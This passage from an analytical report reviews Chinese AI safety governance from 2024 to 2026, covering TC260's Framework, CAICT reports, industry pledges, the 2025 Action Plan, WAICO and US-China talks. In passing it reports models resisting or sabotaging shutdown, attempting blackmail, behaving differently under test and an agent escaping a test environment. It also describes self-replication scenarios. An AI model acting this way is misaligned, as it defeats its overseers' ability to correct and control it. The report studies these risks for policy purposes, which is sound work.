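Including self-awareness in TC260's scenario was unhelpful because it made the scenario sound more remote and tied it to a property that nobody knows how to measure. A system could collect computing power and resist being switched off because doing so helps it finish a task, whether or not it is self-aware. As late as December 2025, Tsinghua CISS found no established Chinese definition of AI loss of control, and proposed one that does not require self-awareness. Under its definition, people have lost control when a system does not operate according to the goals they intended, or when they cannot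 effectively supervise it and intervene.

### Whether the countermeasures would work

The table at the end of the Framework lists one technical measure for the scenario. AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety or health should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". The table lists the same measure for the risk that AI will upset the traditional social order.

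Emergency controls could limit the damage if a runaway system tried to gain power through an electricity grid or a government database and staff could cut it off quickly. But they cover only systems deployed in those sectors, so they would not apply to a model that escaped from a developer's laboratory or an ordinary office assistant. The controls also take effect only after operators notice an emergency. By then, the system may already have copied itself to computers they cannot reach, and turning off the original would not stop the copies.

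The table also lists five governance measures for all the application risks: grading and registering AI systems, tracing AI services, training safety specialists, public education and industry self-regulation, and international cooperation. Registration is the most promising. TC260 wants to register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and to require protection at every stage, including design, research and testing. Unlike the 2023 rules on generative AI, such a rule could cover a dangerous model before its release. But TC260 did not set the threshold or describe the protection, and the Framework is voluntary.

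Two measures that seem more relevant are missing from the scenario's part of the table. One is research on explainability and error correction, meant to prevent harm from unintended decisions by AI systems. The other is a system for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies, with plans and drills. TC260 matched the first to risks from models and algorithms and the second to risks from AI systems, both of which it classed as inherent risks. If it had classed loss of control the same way, these measures would have applied to that risk too.

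Other parts of the Framework could also help with single steps of the scenario, although TC260 wrote most of them for other purposes.

| Step in the scenario | Closest measure elsewhere in the Framework | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining outside resources | Remove features that people might abuse, and keep services within a preset scope | Aimed at human abuse, with no limits on a system's access to money, computing power or passwords |
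| Self-replication | Secure development standards, to protect a model's parameters from theft | Assumes that the thief is an outsider |
| Self-awareness | None | No definition and no test |
| Seeking power and control | Users in key sectors keep AI under human authorisation and can return to manual methods | Covers only those users |

The Framework's advice to developers comes closest to prevention. They should run regular safety tests, try out models in sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a system can affect), and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. They should also develop "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" (methods of making AI behave as people intend). These are sensible precautions against loss of control, but the Framework does not ask anyone to test for self-replication or resource-gathering, the two steps of its own scenario that a laboratory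 could most easily test for. The item that mentions alignment begins with bias in models and training data. The Framework also does not specify any result that should lead a developer to delay a release or stop training.

It would be unfair to expect a full solution from a first edition, since no country had a proven way to control a system like the one in the scenario. TC260 itself wrote that its measures would need continuous updating. But much of what is missing required no scientific breakthrough. For example, TC260 could have asked developers to test for the dangerous abilities it had listed in February and report the results.

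The standards then being drafted did not fill the gap either. SESEC listed four that were out for public comment when the Framework appeared, covering basic requirements for generative AI, data annotation, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. SESEC's summary of the Framework gave bias, poisoned data, illegal activities and fake news as examples of the risks it lists, and did not mention AI escaping control.

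TC260's Framework also changed who was responsible for keeping AI under human control. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative had given that duty to developers. The Framework instead says that users in key sectors should ensure that AI products "remain subject to human control", and that service providers should support users in supervising and controlling AI. Its list for developers has no such line, although a hospital or power company that buys an AI system has much less say over how it behaves than the company that trained it.

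## CAICT reports and industry safety commitments, 2024 to 2026

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has concentrated on the companies that build and sell AI, whereas Framework 1.0 left human control largely to users. In December 2024 it published a guide to managing AI risk, and 17 companies signed a safety pledge CAICT had drafted through AIIA, the industry alliance. CAICT expanded the pledge in July 2025 and published two more reports, in November 2025 and January 2026.

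### What a CAICT report is for

CAICT's *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024) and *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) consist mostly of advice to companies. The 2024 report also includes suggestions for the government, such as a national database of AI risks and grading standards based on both a system's complexity and its use. Neither report states government policy. In the 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a state-owned bank, two mobile operators and several universities for their help, so the report's recommendations probably reflect what large companies consider workable.

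CAICT argues that industry should take on more of AI governance because companies can change their practices faster than lawmakers can change the law. It adds that AI models spread across borders, where national regulators cannot easily oversee them, and that several companies often share responsibility for one product.

Regulators have sometimes taken up ideas from CAICT and AIIA. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made in 2019 and 2020. But those rules dealt with harms that were already visible, so they are weak evidence that regulators would act on advice about AI escaping control.

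CAICT's approach goes back to a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, which it wrote with a research institute of the retailer JD.com. They warned of opaque algorithms, discrimination and leaks of personal data. In 2024 CAICT kept the white paper's principles, beginning with "controllable and reliable", and added a procedure for applying them.

### The report of December 2024

CAICT sorts AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks (内生) are technical flaws, much as in Framework 1.0. Derivative risks (衍生) arise when people use the technology, and CAICT groups them by whom they would harm: individuals and organisations, countries and societies, or humanity. The last group contains AI's energy use and the misuse of its abilities for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. "Derivative" is much broader here than in TC260's later Frameworks, which have a separate class for risks from the use of AI.

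As evidence of the weapons risk, CAICT cites OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, and writes that OpenAI acknowledged the "highest level" of risk on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Singer gives OpenAI's rating as "medium". CAICT may have meant that no earlier OpenAI model had received a higher rating, but its readers would probably think that o1 had received the highest possible rating.

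Most of CAICT's advice is about how companies should identify, assess and respond to risks. To identify risks, a company checks its data, models, software and hardware, and considers how its product might harm people. It also has testers attack the system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) while a "blue team" defends it. Because testing will miss some attacks, the company should keep watching for new ones after release.

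To assess a risk, the company estimates how likely the harm is and what its consequences would be, including lost money, lawsuits, a damaged reputation and harm to society. It then compares the risk's severity with the level it considers acceptable. Risks far above that level get high priority, those at about that level get medium priority, and those far below it get low priority. CAICT wants companies to review these rankings regularly, because a minor risk can become a serious one.

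The company can avoid a risk, reduce it, insure against it, or accept and monitor it. If a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and can't be reduced soon, CAICT says the company should first consider delaying or cancelling deployment. After taking measures, the company compares the remaining risk with its acceptable level to decide whether the system is ready.

This is ordinary corporate risk management, which would suit a bank worried about its chatbot's mistakes but is less suited to catastrophic risks. There is little past experience for estimating the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, and CAICT acknowledged in 2026 that the probability of AI's use in biological and chemical weapons is hard to calculate. The company also sets the acceptable level of risk itself, although nearly all of the harm from a pathogen would fall on other people. The advice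 to delay or cancel covers only deployment, so, like the 2023 rules on generative AI, it does not cover models used internally.

CAICT has little of its own to say about frontier models in 2024. It cites the Bletchley Declaration on misuse and unintended loss of control, and notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute treats autonomy and misuse as core risks. It does not discuss models that deceive their developers. Its figures, which come mostly from other organisations, concern more familiar problems:

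- Stanford University counted 123 major incidents of AI misuse worldwide in 2023.
- The Chinese security company Qi An Xin reported that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000 percent that year.
- By November 2024, developers in China had completed the filing process for 252 generative AI products and nearly 2,500 deep synthesis algorithms.

### Loss of control as a "medium-low" priority

CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity in a 58-page report of 24 November 2025, which Concordia AI summarised. It gave "medium-low priority" to the danger that artificial general intelligence becomes self-aware or escapes control, because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are less severe but already likely.

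That order is reasonable for deciding what a company's safety staff should do this month, but it is a poor guide to long-term preparation. A company that waits for the technology to mature may have too little time left to prevent irreversible harm. CAICT seems to have recognised this, and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation despite the ranking.

The November report's category of "frontier risks" in models consists of self-awareness and "alignment resistance". Concordia AI was surprised to find no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the report, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

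CAICT had much better evidence on cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu for faulty code and for compliance with attackers' requests. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Testers without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

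These tests are more useful than most of what CAICT has published on frontier risk because they measured a dangerous ability in Chinese models already in use. They are also unusual in China. According to Concordia AI, CAICT has itself observed that Chinese evaluations focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

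### The report of January 2026

In January 2026 CAICT kept the division into inherent and derivative risks but had much more to say about control. It describes three kinds of behaviour in advanced models:

- Some models resist being switched off. In tests by the research organisation Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, even after explicit instructions to allow it.
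- Some models use threats or deception. When testers were about to shut down Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, it tried to blackmail them in up to 84 percent of runs.
- Some models behave more safely when they are being tested. CAICT cites a study that found this especially in reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters and in agents with memory.

CAICT names only American models here, though 671 billion parameters is the size of DeepSeek's R1. It lists all three behaviours under inherent risks, as effects of growing capability, whereas Framework 1.0 oddly classifies loss of control as an ethical risk.

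In this part of the report, CAICT gives its own test results only for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It found rates above 10 percent in language models and above 30 percent in models that also handle other media, such as images. It does not list the models or describe the test, so these figures are hard to compare with anyone else's.

CAICT also replaced the three-step procedure with a broader plan called "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are development, deployment and use. At each stage, a company needs both technical safeguards and rules for its staff. During development, for example, it sets its risk criteria, cleans its training data and tests the model. Before deployment, it looks for software flaws and adds filters. Once people use the system, the company controls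 their access and watches for incidents. The plan still includes assessment at the start of a project and whenever a system changes significantly.

For models that hide their behaviour, CAICT recommends "exploring" three kinds of test:

- Developers can confuse a model about whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour to suit.
- They can disguise a test as an ordinary task, especially to check for dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology.
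- They can monitor a model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

This is a clear advance on Framework 1.0, which listed no test for deception. But all the methods come from foreign companies and researchers, such as Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI, and CAICT reports no results from using them on Chinese models.

Other parts of the report are weaker than in 2024. The report mentions weapons of mass destruction only in passing, in remarks about testing and probability and in a description of OpenAI's safety policy. CAICT no longer advises companies to consider delaying or cancelling deployment. The closest it comes is saying that OpenAI's policy allows the company to deploy only models of medium risk or lower.

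CAICT also leaves it unclear how soon it expects loss of control to matter. The report's closing chapter lists content authenticity, explainability, company management and industry-specific testing as priorities for the short and medium term. It places AI that exceeds human intelligence or becomes self-aware in the "distant future" (远期未来), and describes it as very uncertain whether such AI would act in line with humanity's core interests. But the refusals to shut down described some thirty pages earlier took place in 2025. CAICT does not connect them to the later danger, and may see them either as early signs of it or as laboratory curiosities.

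### The AI Safety Commitments

Companies made their own promises in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which came out in the same month as CAICT's first report. The first 17 signatories were:

- The internet and technology groups Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine
- The model developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI
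- The AI and security companies Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and 360
- The telecom operator China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was not among them. By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories.

The pledge resembles an international one from seven months earlier, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The two texts make similar promises, in places with almost the same wording, and Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge. The texts differ most on severe risks.

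| AIIA pledge | Closest Seoul commitments | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a safety leader and team, set "realistic" risk baselines, manage risk throughout development and deployment, and take precautions with open-source releases | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training as appropriate; assign responsibility and resources | AIIA covers open-source releases. Seoul requires thresholds for severe risks. |
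| 2. Red-team models before release or update, and test their reasoning and their reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Red-team models for "severe and novel threats", inside and outside the company | AIIA stresses ordinary reliability and names no dangerous ability. |
| 3. Protect training data from poisoning, and protect business secrets and users' data | Protect unreleased model weights (the parameters that make a model work) from hackers and insiders | AIIA protects the data, while Seoul protects the model. |
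| 4. Monitor software and hardware, test them for security flaws, and plan for incidents | Invest in cybersecurity, and encourage outsiders to report flaws | AIIA goes into more detail on responding to incidents. |
| 5. Disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework, report abilities and limits, and share further details with trusted bodies such as the home government | AIIA does not require a safety framework. |
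| 6. Study risks at the frontier, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and build AI that helps society | Give priority to research on risks to society, and keep improving risk assessment and safeguards | AIIA mentions agents. Seoul links research to keeping risks below its thresholds. |

Under the Seoul commitments, a company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. It must explain how it chose them, give examples, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The closest equivalent in the AIIA pledge is the "safety risk baseline", which the official English version calls "realistic" and the Chinese version describes as 符合实际需求, "in line with actual needs". A company could set its baseline wherever its business required, and the pledge does not say what should happen if a model falls short.

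The AIIA pledge also contains no promise to stop developing or deploying a model. The Seoul signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Their promise goes further than CAICT's advice on cancelling deployment because it also covers development.

In December 2024, CAICT reported that the Seoul signatories would set "risk thresholds" and pause development and deployment if the risks were too great. In January 2026, it summarised the same commitments as a promise to develop frontier AI responsibly and complete specified tests before release, without mentioning the thresholds or the promise to pause.

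Singer suggests that these limits are missing because the government wanted AI to boost the economy and was anxious not to seem to overregulate it after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The range of signatories may be another reason. A threshold for help with biological weapons would matter to DeepSeek or Alibaba, but not much to a company that mainly sells face recognition. AIIA could have solved this by applying the thresholds only to the most capable models, as the Seoul text does.

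Neither text requires outside verification. The AIIA signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" but do not have to let anyone test their models. The Seoul signatories should consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by explaining that none do. Companies also choose their own thresholds, so each decides how strict its Seoul promise to stop is.

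### The revised pledge of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and other member institutes of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA is a network that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reposted CAICT's announcement and the framework's full text.

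The Framework repeats the first five pledges almost word for word and adds a seventh, on international cooperation, public education and sharing AI's benefits. The important change is to the sixth, under which companies should now do more to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景). The text does not list these scenarios, but they could include weapons and cyberattacks.

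The same revision deleted the 2024 pledge's only reference to control, a sentence about assessing bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. CAICT described the revision as adding the prevention of frontier risks. This is true of misuse, but the new text is weaker than the old one on loss of control. AIIA has since led a separate set of safety commitments for AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI.

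The revision still has no thresholds, even though its issuers had called for them elsewhere. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that CnAISDA's founding document advocates "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. When the paper was written, the association had no dedicated staff or budget, and its work was mainly diplomatic.

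Elmgren and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader objected in a comment below the article that the new Framework was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the original pledge. CAICT's announcement partly supports this objection, since it presents the Framework as an initiative of CnAISDA's members and lists no signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

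### What the companies have disclosed

CAICT reports that in July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of how they were carrying out their 2024 pledges. The examples cover safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. The published record is thin, with an average of about 2.4 examples per company for six pledges, but CAICT presents the examples as typical practices, so the companies may well be doing more than they disclosed.

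The disclosures are also self-reported. CAICT writes that future testing, for example in sandboxes or by third parties, could ensure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. When CAICT released the revised pledge, it promised to implement the pledge through "disclosure" and "test verification", and it already runs a tool that could be used for this.

CAICT developed AIIA's AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 organisations and launched it in April 2024. By January 2026 it had over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. It mainly covers prohibited content, data security and social ethics, but a 2025 version adds a frontier category. The pledge does not require signatories to take the test. Like the question banks in TC260-003, the benchmark consists of questions, so it is poorly suited to testing what agents do.

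Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance among the other signatories was patchy.

The closest Chinese equivalent of such a framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which had not signed either pledge. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks. Alongside it, the lab published an analysis of the risks of various Chinese and foreign models. It ran its tests with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

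In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had put limits on cyberattack capabilities. The first AIIA pledge calls for a safety department, and a staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model. But neither pledge requires staged releases, and Moonshot was not among the first companies to sign the AIIA commitments, so the companies may have taken these steps more because their models were becoming more capable than because of the 2024 commitments.

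## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, the day CAICT released its revised safety pledge for companies, the same Shanghai conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan has 13 points addressed to governments, companies, researchers and international organisations, and one of them is about AI safety.

The plan came three months after a Politburo study session on AI, and a few days after the White House published its own AI Action Plan. In that plan, the White House insisted that the United States and its allies must win the AI race, according to *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University review of AI governance since the Shanghai plan. The Chinese plan opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". At the conference, which Fudan University says drew more than 1,500 people from 73 countries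 and regions, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

### The thirteen points

The official English text is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Like the 2023 Initiative, it binds nobody.

| Point | Main request | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities | Build digital infrastructure and spread the use of AI | None |
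| 2. Innovation | Experiment boldly and remove technology barriers | None |
| 3. Industry | Use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and farming | None |
| 4. Infrastructure | Build clean power, networks and data centres, and help the Global South | None |
| 5. Open ecosystem | Build open-source communities across borders | Safety guidelines for those communities |
| 6. Data | Share high-quality data | Privacy, data security and less bias |
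| 7. Environment | Save energy and water | None |
| 8. Standards | Work through the international standards bodies | Standards on security and ethics |
| 9. Public sector | Let public services lead in using AI | Regular safety assessments |
| 10. AI safety | Assess, grade, test and trace AI | The whole point |
| 11. United Nations | Support the new UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | Discussion of safe development |
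| 12. Capacity building | Help developing countries with laboratories, training and data | Mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| 13. Participation | Bring companies and researchers into governance | Safety cooperation between companies |

### The safety provisions

Point 10 reads like a summary of the governance measures in TC260's Framework 1.0. Both documents cover grading, the tracing of AI services, secure development standards, explainability research and the sharing of threat information. The plan omits one of the Framework's more concrete ideas, the registration of systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. It also omits the Framework's list of risks, so foreign officials who read the plan will find measures for addressing AI risk with very little explanation of the risks themselves.

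The first request is for "timely risk assessment", followed by targeted prevention and response. The plan does not specify whether "timely" means before training, before release or after the first reports of harm. The difference may not matter much for a customer service chatbot, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen needs to be assessed before anyone can download it.

The plan also calls on countries to "explore categorized and tiered management approaches" and build a system for testing and evaluating risk. The foreign ministry's 2023 Initiative had connected these two ideas by proposing a testing system based on risk levels. The plan lists them as separate tasks and defines no levels for either.

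The plan's request to share information about risks and threats and to develop emergency responses could be its most useful provision in a crisis. If attackers find a way around the safeguards of one widely used model, developers in other countries need to know quickly. But an alert system needs a definition of a reportable incident, a contact in each country and a deadline for reporting, and the plan includes none of these.

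The Action Plan calls for traceability systems for AI services to prevent "misuse and abuse". Tracing works best when a company runs the model itself and keeps records, but point 5 of the plan encourages more open-source sharing. It calls for secure open-source platforms, technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". "Non-sensitive" implies that developers should withhold some things, but the plan does not explain whether that includes the parameters of a very capable model, or who would decide. It also does not ask developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it openly.

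Two other points deal with assessment. Under point 9, public bodies should regularly assess the AI they use in services such as healthcare, education and transport. This is the only place where the plan links regular assessment to a particular group of systems, but most of these systems could harm patients or passengers and are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Point 12 includes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. This would avoid much duplicate testing if countries trusted one another's testers, but the plan includes no way to check the testers' work.

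### What is missing

The plan contains no scenario in which AI escapes human control and no reference to extinction, catastrophe or weapons. "Controllability" appears twice, both times in a list of values in the introduction. The word "frontier" appears once, in a description of AI as "a new frontier in human development".

The plan sets no capability thresholds either, so no test result would require a developer to add safeguards, delay a release or stop training. It also has no verification measures, which matters more in an international document than in a domestic one. Chinese regulators can demand records from a Chinese company, but a foreign government would have to rely on China's account of what the company had done, and China would have the same problem with American companies.

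### Why the language is milder than in 2023

The 2023 Initiative was vague, but it included the sentence about AI always remaining under human control. It also named terrorists and criminal groups as possible misusers and urged major countries to be prudent about military AI. The plan includes none of this. Its opening line refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges", whereas the Initiative referred to "unpredictable risks", but the plan's later points do not explain why the risks and challenges are unprecedented.

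One explanation is that the drafters were writing for developing countries. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, observed in a late 2025 report that technologically advanced countries focus more on breakthroughs, competition and security risks, while developing countries put access to the technology first. A plan meant to win developing countries' support would naturally concentrate on computing power, training and data. The change was not due to ignorance of the danger, since TC260 had described AI competing with humans for control ten months earlier. The audience alone does not explain it either, because Xi announced the 2023 Initiative to much the same audience, at a Belt and Road forum, and it still mentioned human control.

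A shift in priorities towards development seems more likely. In the Fudan review, Yao and colleagues advise China to put "development" clearly at the centre of AI governance and not let security concerns dominate it. They see a similar shift in the West, where the AI summits in Paris and India played down safety and the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes. The review came out a year after the plan and its authors are academics, so it is better evidence of the general mood than of the drafters' reasons.

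The language may also have become milder because many parties had to accept it. The conference published the plan, which uses "we" throughout. But there is little sign of a real negotiation. The plan lists no signatories, and both the Fudan review and the World Internet Conference report treat it as China's own document.

Another possible explanation is that the drafters thought the Initiative had settled the principles and that an action plan did not need to repeat them. This is less convincing because the plan does not mention the Initiative. The documents it names are all from the UN: the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact.

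### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* shows that a text for an international audience could be much more direct. It openly discusses threats to "human survival" and risks from superintelligence. Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN Security Council in 2023 about extinction, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and several foreign universities.

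They make four recommendations on major global risks:

- Countries should agree to address the risk of AI running out of human control, and set requirements for its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields.
- All countries should be able to take part in monitoring frontier models, with joint testing platforms and standard risk indicators.
- International rules should cover computing power, data and open-source algorithms, to limit the spread of misuse.
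- In an emergency, countries should be able to act together quickly, for example by suspending hazardous research, restricting the spread of technology or halting a dangerous deployment.

The fourth recommendation goes much further than the Action Plan, which mentions emergency response without saying what it would involve. But the recommendation does not specify how serious a risk would have to be or who could order a suspension in a country that refused. The third recommendation is awkward for China, which has long argued for open source and against technology controls. The report itself criticises export controls. It presumably treats limits that one country imposes on its rivals as different from limits that all countries agree on.

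The paper also acknowledges that weak verification and oversight make it difficult to supervise commitments on AI safety. It proposes regular public reviews of whether countries keep their promises and, in the longer term, a UN platform with some oversight powers and obligations that countries accept through international conventions. It compares this with existing arrangements for nuclear safety, aviation and public health.

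The report is advisory, not Chinese policy. Zeng's institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, supplied part of the writing group, so the strong language may be due in large part to Zeng. But the report shows that Chinese institutions close to government were willing to put their names to ideas that the Action Plan's drafters had left out.

### The Fudan review of July 2026

The Fudan researchers published their review for the following year's conference. They write that safety remains a baseline that countries must protect, but that capacity building, access and industrial use have become more prominent. The review still includes a long chapter on AI risks.

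They divide the possible "black swan" events of AI development into machine consciousness, loss of control and deception. On deception, they cite the same blackmail tests of Claude Opus 4 as CAICT. They also report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 percent of runs when testers had not explicitly told it to cooperate. The rate was far lower in the tests CAICT cited, which included that instruction.

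Some of their other evidence is less suitable. As an example of possible loss of control, they cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of closed testing. This shows that the model could do great damage if misused, but it was doing what its testers wanted.

The researchers are more persuasive about timing. Because there is no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, regulators may not notice when it arrives and may miss the chance to prepare, or they may act on a false alarm and hold back useful technology. The researchers propose that countries treat risks according to their severity, drawing red lines around "intolerable" risks and regulating less sensitive uses flexibly.

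Their list of intolerable risks consists of the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems, misjudgements by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and financial systems. The list omits AI-assisted biological weapons, although they warn elsewhere that AI could make such weapons much easier to develop. They also give no measurable threshold for any of the red lines, so a government could agree that systemic loss of control is intolerable and still not know when to stop a project.

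The review also gives some examples of activity in the areas the plan covers. These are mostly development projects, such as open-source models for African and Asian languages, data centres, and a Chinese weather warning system that seven countries had installed by April 2026. The example closest to the plan's safety provisions is a China-ASEAN AI safety network, which ministers agreed to work towards. It would cover safety assessments of algorithms, early warning of model risks, deepfake detection and emergency cooperation. The UN bodies that the plan supports have also started work. A scientific panel of 40 experts now exists, and governments held the first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

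### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's proposal became a treaty within a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026), as well as Belarus, Serbia and Cuba (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*).

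WAICO's stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement does not mention model testing, inspections or incident reports. When China first proposed the organisation, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. These guidelines could cover frontier safety, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they must.

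WAICO's membership limits what it could do about frontier risk. Apart from China, none of the founding members named in these reports is home to a leading developer of frontier models. WAICO might help its members test the AI systems they import, but it would have no authority over American companies. The Fudan researchers describe it as a platform for the Global South, which fits better than comparisons with the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

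WAICO is also outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes, although the Action Plan makes the UN the "main channel" for digital governance. Chinese officials can reply that the agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Still, China can now work through its own organisation when the UN moves too slowly.

The conference that hosted the signing produced two new action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

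### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States was the most important country missing from these arrangements. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution in August, saw a widening divide between the United States and China at the summer's AI summits. The two governments were nevertheless preparing for an official AI dialogue, which Trump and Xi had agreed to during Trump's visit to China in May. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

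In early September, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side and that the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Chinese and US teams discussed AI during trade consultations later that month, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) explains that Trump and Xi had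 agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two sides agreed to discuss machines smarter than humans. Xinhua's English report kept the term "artificial intelligence".

The channel is the closest thing so far to the information sharing and emergency response in the Action Plan, and it connects the two countries where it would matter most. If a Chinese or American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers abroad, a quick warning could help the other government limit the damage and avoid mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack.

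How well this would work depends on details that neither government had published by mid-November. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that an embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report. A government can also only report what it knows, so the channel depends on companies telling their own regulators in time.

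China's aims for the talks were unclear too. Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the Chinese statement after the summit was one page long and light on details. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS complained that Beijing had set out no clear public agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. As a reason to keep talking, the commentary cited a reported incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As of 17 November, the next round of the official dialogue was still pending.

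## Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025

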